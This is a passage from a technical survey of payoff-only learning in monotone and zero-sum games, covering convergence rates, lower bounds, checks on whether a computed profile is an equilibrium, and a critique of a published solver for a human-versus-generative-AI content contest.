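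If the query radius δ stays fixed while the steps shrink, the players converge to the wrong point. With δ = 0.5 and a capacity of 5 for each firm, the average outputs in the three-firm market approach (3.17, 2.17, 0.5) instead of the equilibrium (3.33, 2.33, 0). Firm 3's experiments keep its average output at 0.5, so its rivals produce less.

Biased gradients cause the same problem in other settings. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) study games used to fine-tune language models on human preferences, with players who also care about risk. Most risk measures cannot be estimated without bias from a finite sample, and shrinking the step size does not remove the resulting error. In a strongly monotone game with modulus m, a constant bias b in the joint gradient can move the limit by up to ‖b‖/m. Removing this error requires better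 estimates, which in Bravo and colleagues' algorithm means a smaller radius.

### The rate and its exponents

Bravo and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 gives a rate for strongly monotone games under the same assumptions. If the players use projection with

γ_n = γ/n and δ_n = δ/n^{1/3}, where γ > 1/(6m) and δ is positive and small enough to keep every query feasible,

then the expected squared distance between the played actions and the equilibrium is of order n^(−1/3).

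The exponents come from balancing bias against variance. For γ_n = γ/n^p and δ_n = δ/n^q, the expected squared distance A_n of the pivots satisfies

A_{n+1} ≤ (1 − 2mγ/n^p)A_n + C_1/n^{p+q} + C_2/n^{2p−2q}.

The second term on the right is the bias, of order γ_n δ_n, and the third is the variance, of order γ_n²/δ_n². Each round removes a fraction of order 1/n^p of the current error, so Chung's lemma in effect divides the bias and variance terms by 1/n^p. This leaves a bias of order n^(−q) and a variance of order n^(−(p−2q)).

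A larger q reduces the bias but increases the variance. The slower of the two determines the rate, so the best choice makes the exponents equal, q = p − 2q, which gives q = p/3. The rate is then n^(−p/3), which is fastest at the largest allowed value, p = 1, where q = 1/3 and the rate is n^(−1/3).

Finally, the played actions differ from the pivots by an amount of order δ_n. The squared difference is of order n^(−2/3), which is too small to affect the rate.

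Bravo and colleagues remark that schedules with p between 3/4 and 1 and q = p/3 also achieve n^(−1/3), but their lemma gives only n^(−p/3), which is about n^(−0.27) for p = 0.8. Their proof also has a misprint that matters when tuning the initial radius δ. One formula multiplies the variance term by δ², but the preceding line shows that the term should be divided by δ², so a larger δ reduces the variance.

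### What less information costs

The table compares how many rounds a strongly monotone game takes under each kind of feedback, ignoring constants. For exact gradients it uses the rate e^(−n), although the actual factor per round depends on the game and the step size.

| Feedback | Squared error after n rounds | Rounds for 0.01 | Rounds for 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | e^(−n) | 5 | 10 |
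| Noisy gradients | 1/n | 100 | 10,000 |
| Payoffs only | n^(−1/3) | 1 million | 1 trillion |

A squared error of 0.01 means a distance of 0.1, which is not very precise for outputs of about 3 units. Halving the distance takes 4 times as many rounds with noisy gradients and 64 times as many with payoffs alone. The payoff-only rate is slow partly because of the analysis, since Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, later proved a rate of n^(−1/2) for essentially the same algorithm under an extra smoothness assumption. At that rate, the million rounds would fall to 10,000.

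The constants can widen the gap further. In the market of firms 1 and 2, noisy gradients with errors of variance 1 and steps of 1/n give a squared error of about 1.2/n in the long run, so reaching 0.01 takes about 120 rounds, close to the figure in the table. With payoffs alone, the schedule of Theorem 5.2 with γ = δ = 1 gives a squared error of about 59n^(−1/3), so reaching 0.01 would take about 200 billion rounds. The constant is large because the estimates contain the firms' profits, which are 100/9 and 49/9 at equilibrium, divided by the radius. Doubling the initial radius to 2 would divide the squared error by 4 and the number of rounds by 64, to about 3 billion.

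## Faster payoff-only methods and the limits on them

For players who learn from payoffs alone in strongly monotone games, two improvements tighten the bound on the expected squared distance from equilibrium after T rounds from order T^(−1/3) to order T^(−1/2). One is a closer analysis of Bravo and colleagues' method, and the other is a different way of experimenting. When payoffs are noisy, no payoff-only method can improve on this exponent for all strongly monotone games. In games that are only monotone, the guarantees are weaker and use different measures of error.

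### A better schedule for the one-point method

The one-point estimate has a bias of order δ, the query radius. Bravo and colleagues' proof uses the same bound on the effect of this bias wherever the players are. But close to the equilibrium, a small bias can push the players only a short distance before strong monotonicity pulls them back.

Drusvyatskiy and colleagues exploit this by treating the estimates as unbiased gradients of a slightly different game, in which random perturbations smooth each payoff. If the radius is small enough, the smoothed game is still strongly monotone, with at least half the original modulus, and its equilibrium lies within order δ of the original one. The players therefore face an ordinary problem with noisy gradients. With a fixed radius, their expected squared distance from the original equilibrium after T rounds is of order

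δ² + d²/(δ²T),

where d is the total number of action components. The best radius makes the two terms equal, which gives d/√T. To reach an expected squared distance of ε, the players need on the order of d²/ε² rounds, compared with d²/ε³ under the earlier analysis. The same rate holds for the actions they actually play.

A fixed radius has to suit a target accuracy that the players choose in advance. Players without a target can keep restarting the method, with a smaller radius and a longer run each time, and still get the same rate.

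The proof assumes that the Jacobian of the joint gradient is Lipschitz, because smoothing might otherwise destroy strong monotonicity. A linear Cournot market satisfies this automatically, since its Jacobian is constant. But the exponent does not depend on the assumption. Let Cδ_t bound the bias in round t, and let A_t be the expected squared distance of the pivots. The bias adds at most 2γ_t Cδ_t times the current distance, which is no more than γ_t m times the squared distance plus γ_t C²δ_t²/m. Strong monotonicity absorbs the first part, and what remains is

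A_{t+1} ≤ (1 − mγ_t)A_t + γ_t C²δ_t²/m + γ_t²V²/δ_t².

With γ_t = γ/t and δ_t = δ/t^{1/4}, both added terms are of order t^(−3/2), so Chung's lemma gives a rate of t^(−1/2) if γ > 1/(2m). The radius δ_t shrinks more slowly than in Bravo and colleagues' schedule, which uses t^(−1/3).

In the market with only firms 1 and 2, the new schedule with γ = δ = 1 gives a squared error of about 67/√T in the long run. The error falls to 0.01 after about 45 million rounds instead of 200 billion.

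### Queries shaped by a barrier

In *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, Lin and colleagues change the experiment itself. Their players do not use a safety ball. Each player has a self-concordant barrier R, a function that rises to infinity at the edge of the action set and whose curvature changes only gradually, in a precise sense. For a quantity between 0 and B, a suitable choice is

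R(x) = −log x − log(B − x).

Its second derivative is 1/x² + 1/(B − x)². The distance 1/√R''(x) is smaller than both x and B − x, so a player at x who experiments within this distance never leaves the action set. When an action has several components, the matrix of second derivatives defines an ellipsoid around x that fits inside the set. For example, suppose a bidder with a budget of 4 bids 0.1 on one resource and 2 on another. The ellipsoid allows changes of about 0.1 in the first bid and 1.4 in the second, whereas a sphere could have a radius of at most 0.1.

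In round t, a player with pivot x_i and Rosen weight λ_i does the following:

1. Compute the matrix M = (∇²R(x_i) + η_t m(t + 1)I/λ_i)^(−1/2), where η_t is the step size.
2. Draw a random direction z_i of length 1 and play x_i + Mz_i.
3. Observe the payoff û_i and form the estimate v̂_i = d_i û_i M⁻¹z_i.
4. Move to the pivot x'_i that maximises η_t⟨v̂_i, x'_i − x_i⟩ − η_t m(t + 1)‖x'_i − x_i‖²/(2λ_i) − D_R(x'_i, x_i).

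The modulus m shrinks the experiments over time in the first line and adds a quadratic penalty to the usual mirror step in the last line.

In the market of firms 1 and 2 with capacities of 5, no profit or loss exceeds 20.25, and the step size that the theorem prescribes is 1/(81√t). The distance between a firm's pivot and its actual output is then:

| Pivot | Round 1 | Round 10,000 | Round 1,000,000 |
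|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2.5 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Close to zero, the barrier determines the distance, so a nearly idle firm experiments only with tiny outputs. Under the safety ball, such a firm had to produce a substantial amount in half of all rounds. Further from the edges, the quadratic term determines the distance, which shrinks like t^(−1/4), as in the improved schedule for the simpler method.

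The convergence proof tracks the weighted divergence from equilibrium plus (η_t m t/2) times the squared distance. A small ellipsoid makes the estimate v̂_i large, but Mv̂_i = d_i û_i z_i has length at most d_i L, where L bounds the payoffs, so the noise stays bounded when measured on the scale of the ellipsoid. With η_t = 1/(2dL√t), each round adds a term of order 1/t to the tracked quantity, for a total of order log T. The factor multiplying the squared distance grows like √T/d, so the expected squared distance of the played actions from equilibrium is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

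A player with a strongly concave payoff also has regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the rivals do. This is the best possible order, and "doubly optimal" in the title refers to both this regret bound and the convergence rate.

Each player needs to know in advance a barrier for its own action set, the modulus m, its weight λ_i, the payoff bound L and the dimension d. In a Cournot market, m is the slope of demand and d is the number of firms, so a firm that doesn't know how many rivals it has cannot set the prescribed step size. The simpler method still needs a lower bound on m, but not L or d.

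Each step also takes more computation. Lin and colleagues note that the update has no closed form in general, so players must solve it numerically. A firm choosing a single quantity between two limits would have to find the root of an increasing function, which bisection does reliably. With projection, the firm would only have to clip a number to those limits.

### What the experiments test

Lin and colleagues compare the two methods in simulated Cournot markets. Every firm has a capacity of 1 and a unit cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the price is a − bQ. The 16 settings combine 10, 20, 50 or 100 firms with a = 10 or 20 and b = 0.05 or 0.1. Each method ran for 1,000 rounds in 10 independent trials. The error is the distance from equilibrium divided by one plus the length of the equilibrium profile, so it is a relative distance, not the squared distance in the theorems. The average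 errors were:

| Firms | b | Simpler method, a = 10 | Barrier method, a = 10 | Simpler method, a = 20 | Barrier method, a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.086 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.090 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
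| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.059 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

In the Cournot markets, the barrier method has the lower error in seven settings and the simpler method in nine, including all eight with a = 20. For these markets, the figures don't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that their method is superior in practice.

The markets are also a weak test. If all N firms produce at capacity, firm i's gradient is a − b(N + 1) − c_i, which is at least 3.9 in every setting except the one with 100 firms, a = 10 and b = 0.1. Gradients only rise when firms produce less, so in the other 15 settings each firm's best action is to produce at capacity whatever its rivals do. These settings test how closely a method approaches a corner despite noisy estimates, but not whether it can find an equilibrium in which the firms' outputs depend on one another.

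In the remaining setting, the gradient at full capacity is negative for every firm. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium price would be about 0.95, with roughly 85 firms at capacity, 10 at intermediate outputs and 5 idle. The simpler method has an error of 0.022, a fifth of the barrier method's. This error was probably measured at the pivots, the centres of the firms' experiments, because the simpler method's query radius at round 1,000 is 0.1. Each firm's output would then be 0.1 above or below its pivot, which alone would give a relative distance of almost 0.1.

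The step sizes also don't meet the theorems' conditions. For the barrier method, Lin and colleagues use 1/(2√t) without the factor 1/(dL), although profits can reach almost 10 or 20. For the simpler method, they use 1/(20mt), but Bravo and colleagues' rate requires a step size greater than 1/(6mt).

In Kelly auctions, the barrier method's error is lower in all 16 settings, at 0.14 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 to 4.1 for the simpler method. But much of the difference comes from the step-size schedules. With 100 bidders who each have a budget of 1, the formula for the modulus m gives at most one millionth, so the simpler method's step size of 1/(20mt) is still at least 50 in round 1,000. With steps this large, a single noisy estimate can move the bids from one extreme to the other. For the barrier method, Lin and colleagues chose step sizes of 1/(20√t) or 1/(100√t), depending on the number of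 bidders.

In a third test, a zero-sum version of linear regression, both methods still had a relative error above 0.9 after 5,000 rounds. One player's action has at least 1,000 components, so d/√T is still above 14, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful yet.

### How fast any method can be

The lower bound comes from single-player problems, which are the simplest strongly monotone games. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) considers a player who observes noisy payoffs and may query any point. For every strategy, there is a smooth and strongly concave payoff function for which the player's expected shortfall from the maximum is at least 0.004d/√T, as long as d/√T is at most 1. For the payoff functions in the proof, the shortfall is at most 1.75 times the squared distance from the optimum, so the expected squared distance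 is also at least of order d/√T.

In one dimension, the proof uses the payoff

−x² + ex/(1 + (x/e)²),

where e is either μ or −μ for some small μ. The two optima lie on opposite sides of zero, at a distance of order μ. But the two payoffs differ by at most μ² at any x, so the player needs on the order of 1/μ⁴ noisy observations to tell them apart. After T rounds, a μ of order T^(−1/4) is still undetectable, which leaves a squared error of order T^(−1/2).

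This argument requires noise, because a single player who sees exact payoffs could measure the gradient almost perfectly by comparing the payoffs of two nearby actions. Lin and colleagues also analyse their method with noisy payoffs, where it matches Shamir's bound up to logarithmic factors.

Quadratic payoffs are easier. The payoffs ex − x²/2 with e = μ and e = −μ differ by 2μ at x = 1, so about 1/μ² observations far from the optimum are enough to tell them apart. Shamir's method for quadratic payoffs keeps the query radius fixed and reaches a payoff shortfall of order d²/T. It requires the optimum to lie at least a fixed distance inside the action set, unless the player may also query slightly outside the set.

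The same idea works in a linear Cournot market because independent perturbations that average to zero do not change the average of a linear gradient. If firms 1 and 2 keep their pivots between 1 and 4, always experiment with a radius of 1 and use steps of 1/t, the squared distance of their pivots from equilibrium is about 90/T after T rounds. It therefore reaches 0.01 after about 9,000 rounds instead of 45 million.

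However, the outputs never settle. Each firm keeps producing one unit more or less than its pivot, which at equilibrium costs it an average of one unit of profit per round. Shamir proves that this conflict between learning the equilibrium and earning profits along the way is unavoidable, since the average regret per round is at least of order d/√T even for quadratic payoffs. A fixed radius therefore suits a program that only has to report the equilibrium, but not firms that want to earn equilibrium profits while they learn. It also doesn't suit firm 3 in the original market, whose equilibrium output is zero.

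### Monotone games without a modulus

Without strong monotonicity, there is no pull toward equilibrium of known strength to offset the noise in the estimates. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2019) extends an earlier payoff-based algorithm from strongly monotone to monotone games. It guarantees that play eventually converges but gives no rate. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2020) gives a payoff-only method that also keeps actions within the allowed sets at all times and ensures that the players have no regret, a combination that previous methods for these games lacked. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour bound the regret but note that the bound may not be tight.

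Dong, Wang and Yu give a rate of T^(−1/4) in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*. Their algorithm follows the barrier method, except that it replaces the quadratic penalty with the Bregman divergence of a second function p. This function may curve no more than the players' payoffs do, up to a constant factor. The rate applies to the expected divergence from the nearest equilibrium, measured with p, so its meaning depends on the game.

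In the circling game with fourth powers, p can be (x_i − 1)⁴/4. A deviation of y_i from equilibrium then has a divergence of (3/4)y_i⁴, so a divergence of order T^(−1/4) corresponds to a distance of order T^(−1/16). Ignoring constants, getting within 0.1 of equilibrium takes 10¹⁶ rounds. In the original circling game, each payoff is linear in the player's own action, so p must be linear as well. Its divergence is then zero everywhere, so every point satisfies the guarantee. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be vacuous in this way.

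For payoffs that are linear in a player's own action, they modify the algorithm and prove a rate of T^(−1/6) for the payoff gap, the players' total gain from deviating. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, point out that this rate holds only for the expected actions. If players started at a random point on a circle around the equilibrium and kept moving along it, their expected actions would be exactly at equilibrium even though their actual actions never got closer to it.

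### Finite zero-sum games with sampled actions

More precise limits exist for zero-sum games with finitely many actions, but they assume a different kind of feedback. Each player assigns a probability to each action, draws one action at random using those probabilities, and observes only the resulting payoff. In matching pennies, two players who choose each side with probability 1/2 see wins and losses in random order. If the probabilities were the players' continuous actions, they would instead observe the expected payoff, which is zero every round.

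Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that last-iterate convergence is harder than average convergence under payoff-only feedback. The gap of the average strategies can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2). If players do not see their opponent's actions, no method can guarantee that the latest strategies have a root-mean-square gap below order T^(−1/4) or an expected gap below order T^(−1/3).

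The proof uses a game with two actions each, in which the row player loses one unit with these probabilities:

| | Column player's first action | Column player's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row player's first action | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row player's second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player should choose each action with probability 1/2, whatever ε is. The row player should choose the first action with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), so it needs to know ε. But if the column player plays optimally, both of the row player's actions lose half the time, so the row player can't learn ε from the results.

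The row player can learn only if the column player deviates. If the column player's probability is off by s, the results in the games with ε and −ε differ by at most 4sε on average. After T rounds, the row player can tell the two games apart only if ε is at least of order 1/(s√T). The column player's error adds a gap of order s, and the row player's ignorance of ε adds one of order 1/(s√T). The best compromise is s = T^(−1/4), which makes both gaps of order T^(−1/4).

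If only the expected gap matters, the column player can instead deviate strongly in a few random rounds. Deviating in a share q of the rounds adds q to the expected gap and reduces the row player's error to about 1/√(qT). These two terms are equal when q = T^(−1/3).

Earlier methods did not reach these limits. Cai and colleagues improved the rate from T^(−1/8) to T^(−1/5), with high probability, by turning average strategies into last iterates. *The Harder Path* gives two methods that match the limits up to logarithmic factors. One alternates between exploring and playing the best current strategies, but both players must explore in the same rounds, which requires a shared random number. The other adds an entropy penalty and works without coordination, but the players must know T in advance.

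*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed both drawbacks. Each player uses mirror descent with the log barrier and adds a log-barrier penalty that fades roughly like t^(−1/4). With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, in every round t. The constants in the proof are large, but Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that they are reasonable in practice.

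Players who see their opponent's actions, such as firms that can see their competitors' prices, can avoid the lower bound. In the game above, the row player can then compare the first action's results separately for each of the column player's actions, which reveals ε even if the column player chooses each with probability 1/2. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability in all finite zero-sum games.

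Even so, the players cannot simply stop using actions that look bad. In the following game, the entries are the row player's expected losses and ε is small and unknown:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

The pair (row 3, column 3) has a gap of 2ε. To measure ε, the players must sometimes play row 2 against column 3 or row 3 against column 2, which both have gaps above 1. The algorithm therefore never drops an action completely. At the start of each period, it solves an estimate of the game with a log barrier that keeps every probability positive. Each period is twice as long as the last, so the algorithm changes its strategy only about log t times in t rounds.

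### Bilinear games with continuous actions

Maiti and colleagues' result covers zero-sum games with continuous actions and a payoff of the form xᵀAy, including the circling game. The players observe the payoff of the actions they play, without sampling. With high probability, the gap falls like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. The exponent is the same as for finite games, but Maiti and colleagues stress that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable. The lower bound for sampled actions does not show that T^(−1/4) is optimal here.

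The algorithm again compares two payoffs, an approach that failed earlier for firms that expanded and contracted together. In each phase, every player stays close to a base action x̄. The player plays x̄ in about half the rounds, chosen at random, and in the others moves a small fraction λ of the way from x̄ towards a random action z. To estimate the payoff from playing z, the player takes a payoff from the second kind of round, subtracts (1 − λ) times a payoff from the first kind, and divides the result by λ.

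The noise from the opponent's moves stays bounded because those moves are proportional to λ, which offsets the division by a small λ. It averages out over the phase because the two players randomise independently. Phase k lasts about k³ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, and leaves a gap of order 1/k. The first k phases together take about k⁴ rounds, which gives the rate of T^(−1/4).

### Comparing the rates

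The exponents in the literature refer to different measures of error. A squared distance to the equilibrium of order T^(−1/2) means a distance of order T^(−1/4). On compact sets with smooth payoffs, the payoff gap is at most a constant times the distance, so this guarantees a gap of order T^(−1/4) in general. If the equilibrium of a strongly monotone game is in the interior of the action sets, each player's gradient is zero there, and the gap is of the same order as the squared distance, T^(−1/2).

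The table omits logarithmic factors and constants. "Own payoff" means the payoff of the continuous action played, and "sampled payoff" means the payoff from randomly drawn discrete actions. The rates apply to the latest round, except in the second and third rows, where they apply to the point a single player finally reports.

| Game class | Feedback | Error measure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
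| Strongly monotone | Own payoff | Expected squared distance | T^(−1/3), improved to T^(−1/2) | Bravo and colleagues; Drusvyatskiy and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| One player, smooth and strongly concave | Own payoff with noise | Expected payoff shortfall | T^(−1/2), the best possible | Shamir |
| One player, quadratic, optimum away from the boundary | Own payoff with noise | Expected payoff shortfall | 1/T, the best possible | Shamir |
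| Monotone | Own payoff | Convergence to equilibrium | No rate | Tatarenko and Kamgarpour |
| Monotone | Own payoff | Expected Bregman divergence, which may be vacuous | T^(−1/4) | Dong and colleagues |
| Monotone, linear in own action | Own payoff | Payoff gap of the expected actions | T^(−1/6) | Dong and colleagues |
| Zero-sum, bilinear, convex action sets | Own payoff | Payoff gap, with high probability | T^(−1/4) | Maiti and colleagues |
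| Zero-sum, finite | Sampled payoff | Expected payoff gap | T^(−1/3), the best possible | Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Zero-sum, finite | Sampled payoff | Payoff gap, with high probability | T^(−1/4), the best possible | Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 |
| Zero-sum, finite | Sampled payoff and opponent's action | Payoff gap, with high probability | T^(−1/2), the best possible | Hait and colleagues |

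## Testing the output, with a published solver as the example

A program that runs the method returns a profile whether or not the players have reached an equilibrium. We can't rely on a convergence theorem to show that they have if one of its assumptions fails or is hard to check. But testing whether a profile is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one, and the tests don't depend on how the program found the profile.

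### The residual

The residual is the length of the next projected step. In a concave game it is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and in a strongly monotone game it also bounds the distance to the equilibrium. Let p be the profile after a projected step of size γ from x, and write e = x − p, d = x − x⋆ and w = v(x) − v(x⋆). Adding the projection inequality at p to the first-order condition at x⋆ gives

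⟨e + γw, e − d⟩ ≤ 0.

Expanding this and using strong monotonicity and the Lipschitz constant gives

‖x − x⋆‖ ≤ (1 + γL)/(γm) × residual.

*Variational Inequalities Governed By Strongly Pseudomonotone Operators* (2018) recommends error bounds of this kind as stopping criteria. In the three-firm market with γ = 0.2, the factor is 9. After 20 rounds the next step is 0.0016 long, so the outputs are within 0.015 of equilibrium. The actual distance is 0.008.

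The factor contains 1/γ because a small step size makes every step short. A program should therefore divide the step length by γ before comparing it with a tolerance, or calculate the residual with a fixed step size of 1.

If the tangent residual is at most ε, the distance to equilibrium is at most ε/m, and this bound needs no Lipschitz constant. *Computation of Strong Solutions to Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2026) notes the same bound for what it calls the operator residual. But this test may reject a good profile when some players are idle.

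The gap is less useful as a test when actions have no upper limit. After those 20 rounds firm 1's gradient is still 0.006. Without a capacity limit, the gap includes arbitrarily large moves in that direction, so it is infinite. *A Fast Optimistic Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2023) avoids this by considering only moves within a ball around a solution. This helps in proofs, but a program can't use it when the solution is unknown. Cai and colleagues centre the ball on the current profile instead, which makes the gap computable.

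### Why a small gradient is the wrong stopping rule

Many programs stop when the norm of the joint gradient falls below a tolerance. This works if every action is positive at equilibrium and no other constraint binds. In the three-firm market, however, firm 3 produces nothing at equilibrium and its gradient there is −8/3, so the norm of the joint gradient approaches 8/3 instead of zero.

In the run from (1, 1, 1), the norm falls from 6.5 to 2.4 by the fourth round and then rises towards 8/3 as the firms approach equilibrium. No allowed profile has a norm below 2.41. A program with a tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore always run to its round limit, and the user could not tell a successful run from a failed one, a problem that binding budgets also cause.

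In a strongly monotone game, the rule's only possible error is to reject a point that is close to equilibrium, because the players are within ε/m of equilibrium whenever the gradient norm falls to ε. The residual gives a similar guarantee and also goes to zero when some players are idle at equilibrium.

### Gains from deviating

The most direct test applies the definition of an equilibrium by calculating how much each player would gain by switching to a best response while the others' actions stay fixed. *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* (2024) calls the sum of these gains the exploitability. It is zero if and only if the actions form an equilibrium, even if payoffs are not concave, provided that the search for a best response covers the whole action set.

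This test also catches programming errors that the residual misses. Suppose a programmer forgets the term −x_i in the Cournot gradient, which accounts for the fall in price on the units a firm already sells. The firms then converge to (9, 0, 0), where the price equals firm 1's cost. The residual is zero there when calculated from the wrong gradient. But firm 1 earns nothing and could earn 20.25 by halving its output, which the deviation test would show.

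A small gain from deviating does not always mean that the actions are close to an equilibrium. In the three-firm market, a firm that produces a positive amount and has gradient v_i gains v_i²/4 by switching to its best response, if that response is also positive. After 20 rounds, firms 1 and 2 could each gain only 0.000008, although their outputs are still 0.006 away from equilibrium. The difference between gain and distance is larger when payoffs are flatter.

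The gain also depends on the payoff's units. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), a study of firms that compete over several periods, therefore also reports each gain as a share of the best-response payoff.

If payoffs are concave and actions have one component, finding the best response is easy. Otherwise a program may have to search a grid. If the action is a single quantity and the payoff's second derivative in it is at most M in absolute value, a grid with spacing h underestimates the largest possible gain by at most Mh²/8. In the Cournot market M = 2, so with a spacing of 0.01 the error is at most 0.000025.

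Grids become impractical when players choose strategies for several stages. The computation needed for the check in *Algorithmic Predation* grows exponentially with the number of stages, and with a grid parameter of 32 the check could handle only four stages. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) adds that even for games with one stage, the guarantees for such checks are limited and rest on strong assumptions. Finding a profitable deviation shows that the strategies are not an equilibrium, but failing to find one proves little unless we can bound how much a player could gain from deviations the search missed.

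### Reruns and closed forms

If runs from different starting points reach different profiles, either the game has several equilibria or some runs have not converged. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. The runs can all miss an equilibrium that repels them, as in the game of the two partners, or all reach an attractor that is not an equilibrium, as in the zero-sum games of Mazumdar and colleagues.

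Rerunning with a smaller step size helps detect orbits, because orbits usually shrink with the step size while equilibria stay where they are. A run with a quarter of the step size needs about four times as many rounds to cover the same distance. If the players end up closer together than in the first run, the first run had not converged.

Most models have a special case, such as identical players, that we can solve in closed form by hand. We can test the code by comparing its output with that solution. A match shows that the program handles that case correctly, but not that its step size suits other parameters.

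| Test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual | The first-order condition nearly holds; with m and L, the distance to equilibrium | The gradient formula, or a payoff that is not concave |
| Small gain for every player | No player has much reason to deviate | The actions, if payoffs are flat; the search, if it is incomplete |
| Same result from other starts | No sign of a second attractor | Equilibria that repel, or a false attractor |
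| Same result with smaller steps | No sign of an orbit | The profile may still not be an equilibrium |
| Match with a closed form | The code works in that case | Other parameter values |

### Symptoms and their causes

When a run fails these tests, the way it fails usually points to the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions jump between high and low values in alternate rounds | The step is too long for the direction in which gradients change fastest | Halve the step until the jumps die out |
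| Actions circle slowly at a steady distance | The pull towards equilibrium is too weak to offset the overshoot | Use the optimistic or extragradient method |
| A quantity stays at zero despite a positive gradient | An entropy update started at zero, or rounding turned a tiny quantity into zero | Start with positive quantities, or use projection |
| One step is enormous, or the program divides by zero | Total effort in a contest came close to zero | Start higher, shorten the steps, or add a minimum effort |
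| Actions stop moving but the program keeps running | The stopping rule uses the raw gradient and some players are idle | Use the residual |

The second symptom is easy to mistake for slow convergence because each step is short. *Residual Feedback for Transformed-State Equilibrium Seeking via General Variational Inequalities* (2026) gives a numerical example of a monotone problem that is not cocoercive, where its one-step method diverges but a version that evaluates the residual twice per round converges.

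### A contest against generative AI

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, use multi-agent mirror descent to study a market for online content. Each of n human creators chooses how much content x_ik to make on each of K topics. The amounts are non-negative, have no upper limit and account for quality as well as quantity. Let s_k be the total human content on topic k. Creator i's payoff is

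u_i(x) = Σ_k μ_k x_ik/G_k(s_k) − c_i(x_i), where G_k(s) = s^(ζ_k) + α_k s^(β_k).

(Yao and colleagues write γ for the exponent ζ, but here γ is the step size.)

The formula comes from splitting each topic's audience in proportion to content. The audience is μs^(1−ζ), so more content attracts more viewers if ζ is below 1. The AI system makes αs^(β+1−ζ) units of content. Its output grows with human content because it learns from that content, but it is not a player. If ζ = 1 and there is no AI, each topic is a Tullock contest for a prize of μ. If ζ = 1 and β = 0, the AI system makes a fixed amount α of content, which acts like the entry barrier in a Kelly auction.

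Yao and colleagues prove that the game is strictly monotone if every β is between 0 and 1. They use the matrix test with equal weights. For one topic, the negative of the symmetrised matrix H is μ/G³ times

P·M + (G'G/s − P)·s(I + 11ᵀ),

plus the second derivatives of the costs. Here P = G'² − GG''/2, and M has diagonal entries 2(s − x_i) and off-diagonal entries s − x_i − x_j. For any change d in the creators' efforts,

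dᵀMd = Σ_i d_i²(s − x_i) + Σ_k x_k(Σ_{j≠k} d_j)²,

where k now runs over creators. This is never negative, and neither is dᵀ(I + 11ᵀ)d. The proof therefore only has to show that P and G'G/s − P are not negative either.

For P this is immediate, because G never curves upwards when its exponents are between 0 and 1. For the other coefficient, write p = s^ζ and q = αs^β. Multiplying it by 2s² gives

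ζ(1 − ζ)p² + β(1 − β)q² + (ζ + ζ² + β + β² − 4ζβ)pq.

The first two terms are not negative. In the third, ζ is at least ζ² and β is at least β², so the bracket is at least 2(ζ − β)². If the audience grew faster with human content than the AI system's output does, β would be negative. The second term would then be negative too, and this argument would fail.

Yao and colleagues state that the last coefficient is strictly positive whenever α is positive. However, it is zero when ζ = β = 1, though the game is then a Tullock contest with a smaller prize. In their main experiments with one topic, strictly convex costs make the game strictly monotone in any case.

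### The solver and the theorem it cites

The solver uses exact gradients and projection:

1. Start every quantity at 0.1.
2. Calculate every creator's gradient at the current profile.
3. Replace each quantity x by max(x + 0.05v, 0), where v is its gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the norm of the joint gradient is below 0.0001, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

Yao and colleagues describe this as the algorithm of Bravo and colleagues with exact gradients in place of estimates. They cite Theorem 5.1 for the claim that it converges to the equilibrium with probability 1. The version that Yao and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 keeps the solver, its default settings and this claim. But the theorem and the solver differ in several respects:

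| | Theorem 5.1 | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Strictly monotone | Strictly monotone if β is between 0 and 1 |
| Action sets | Compact | No upper limit |
| Gradients | Lipschitz | Unbounded as total content approaches zero |
| Feedback | Payoffs only | Exact gradients |
| Step size | Shrinks to zero | Always 0.05 |
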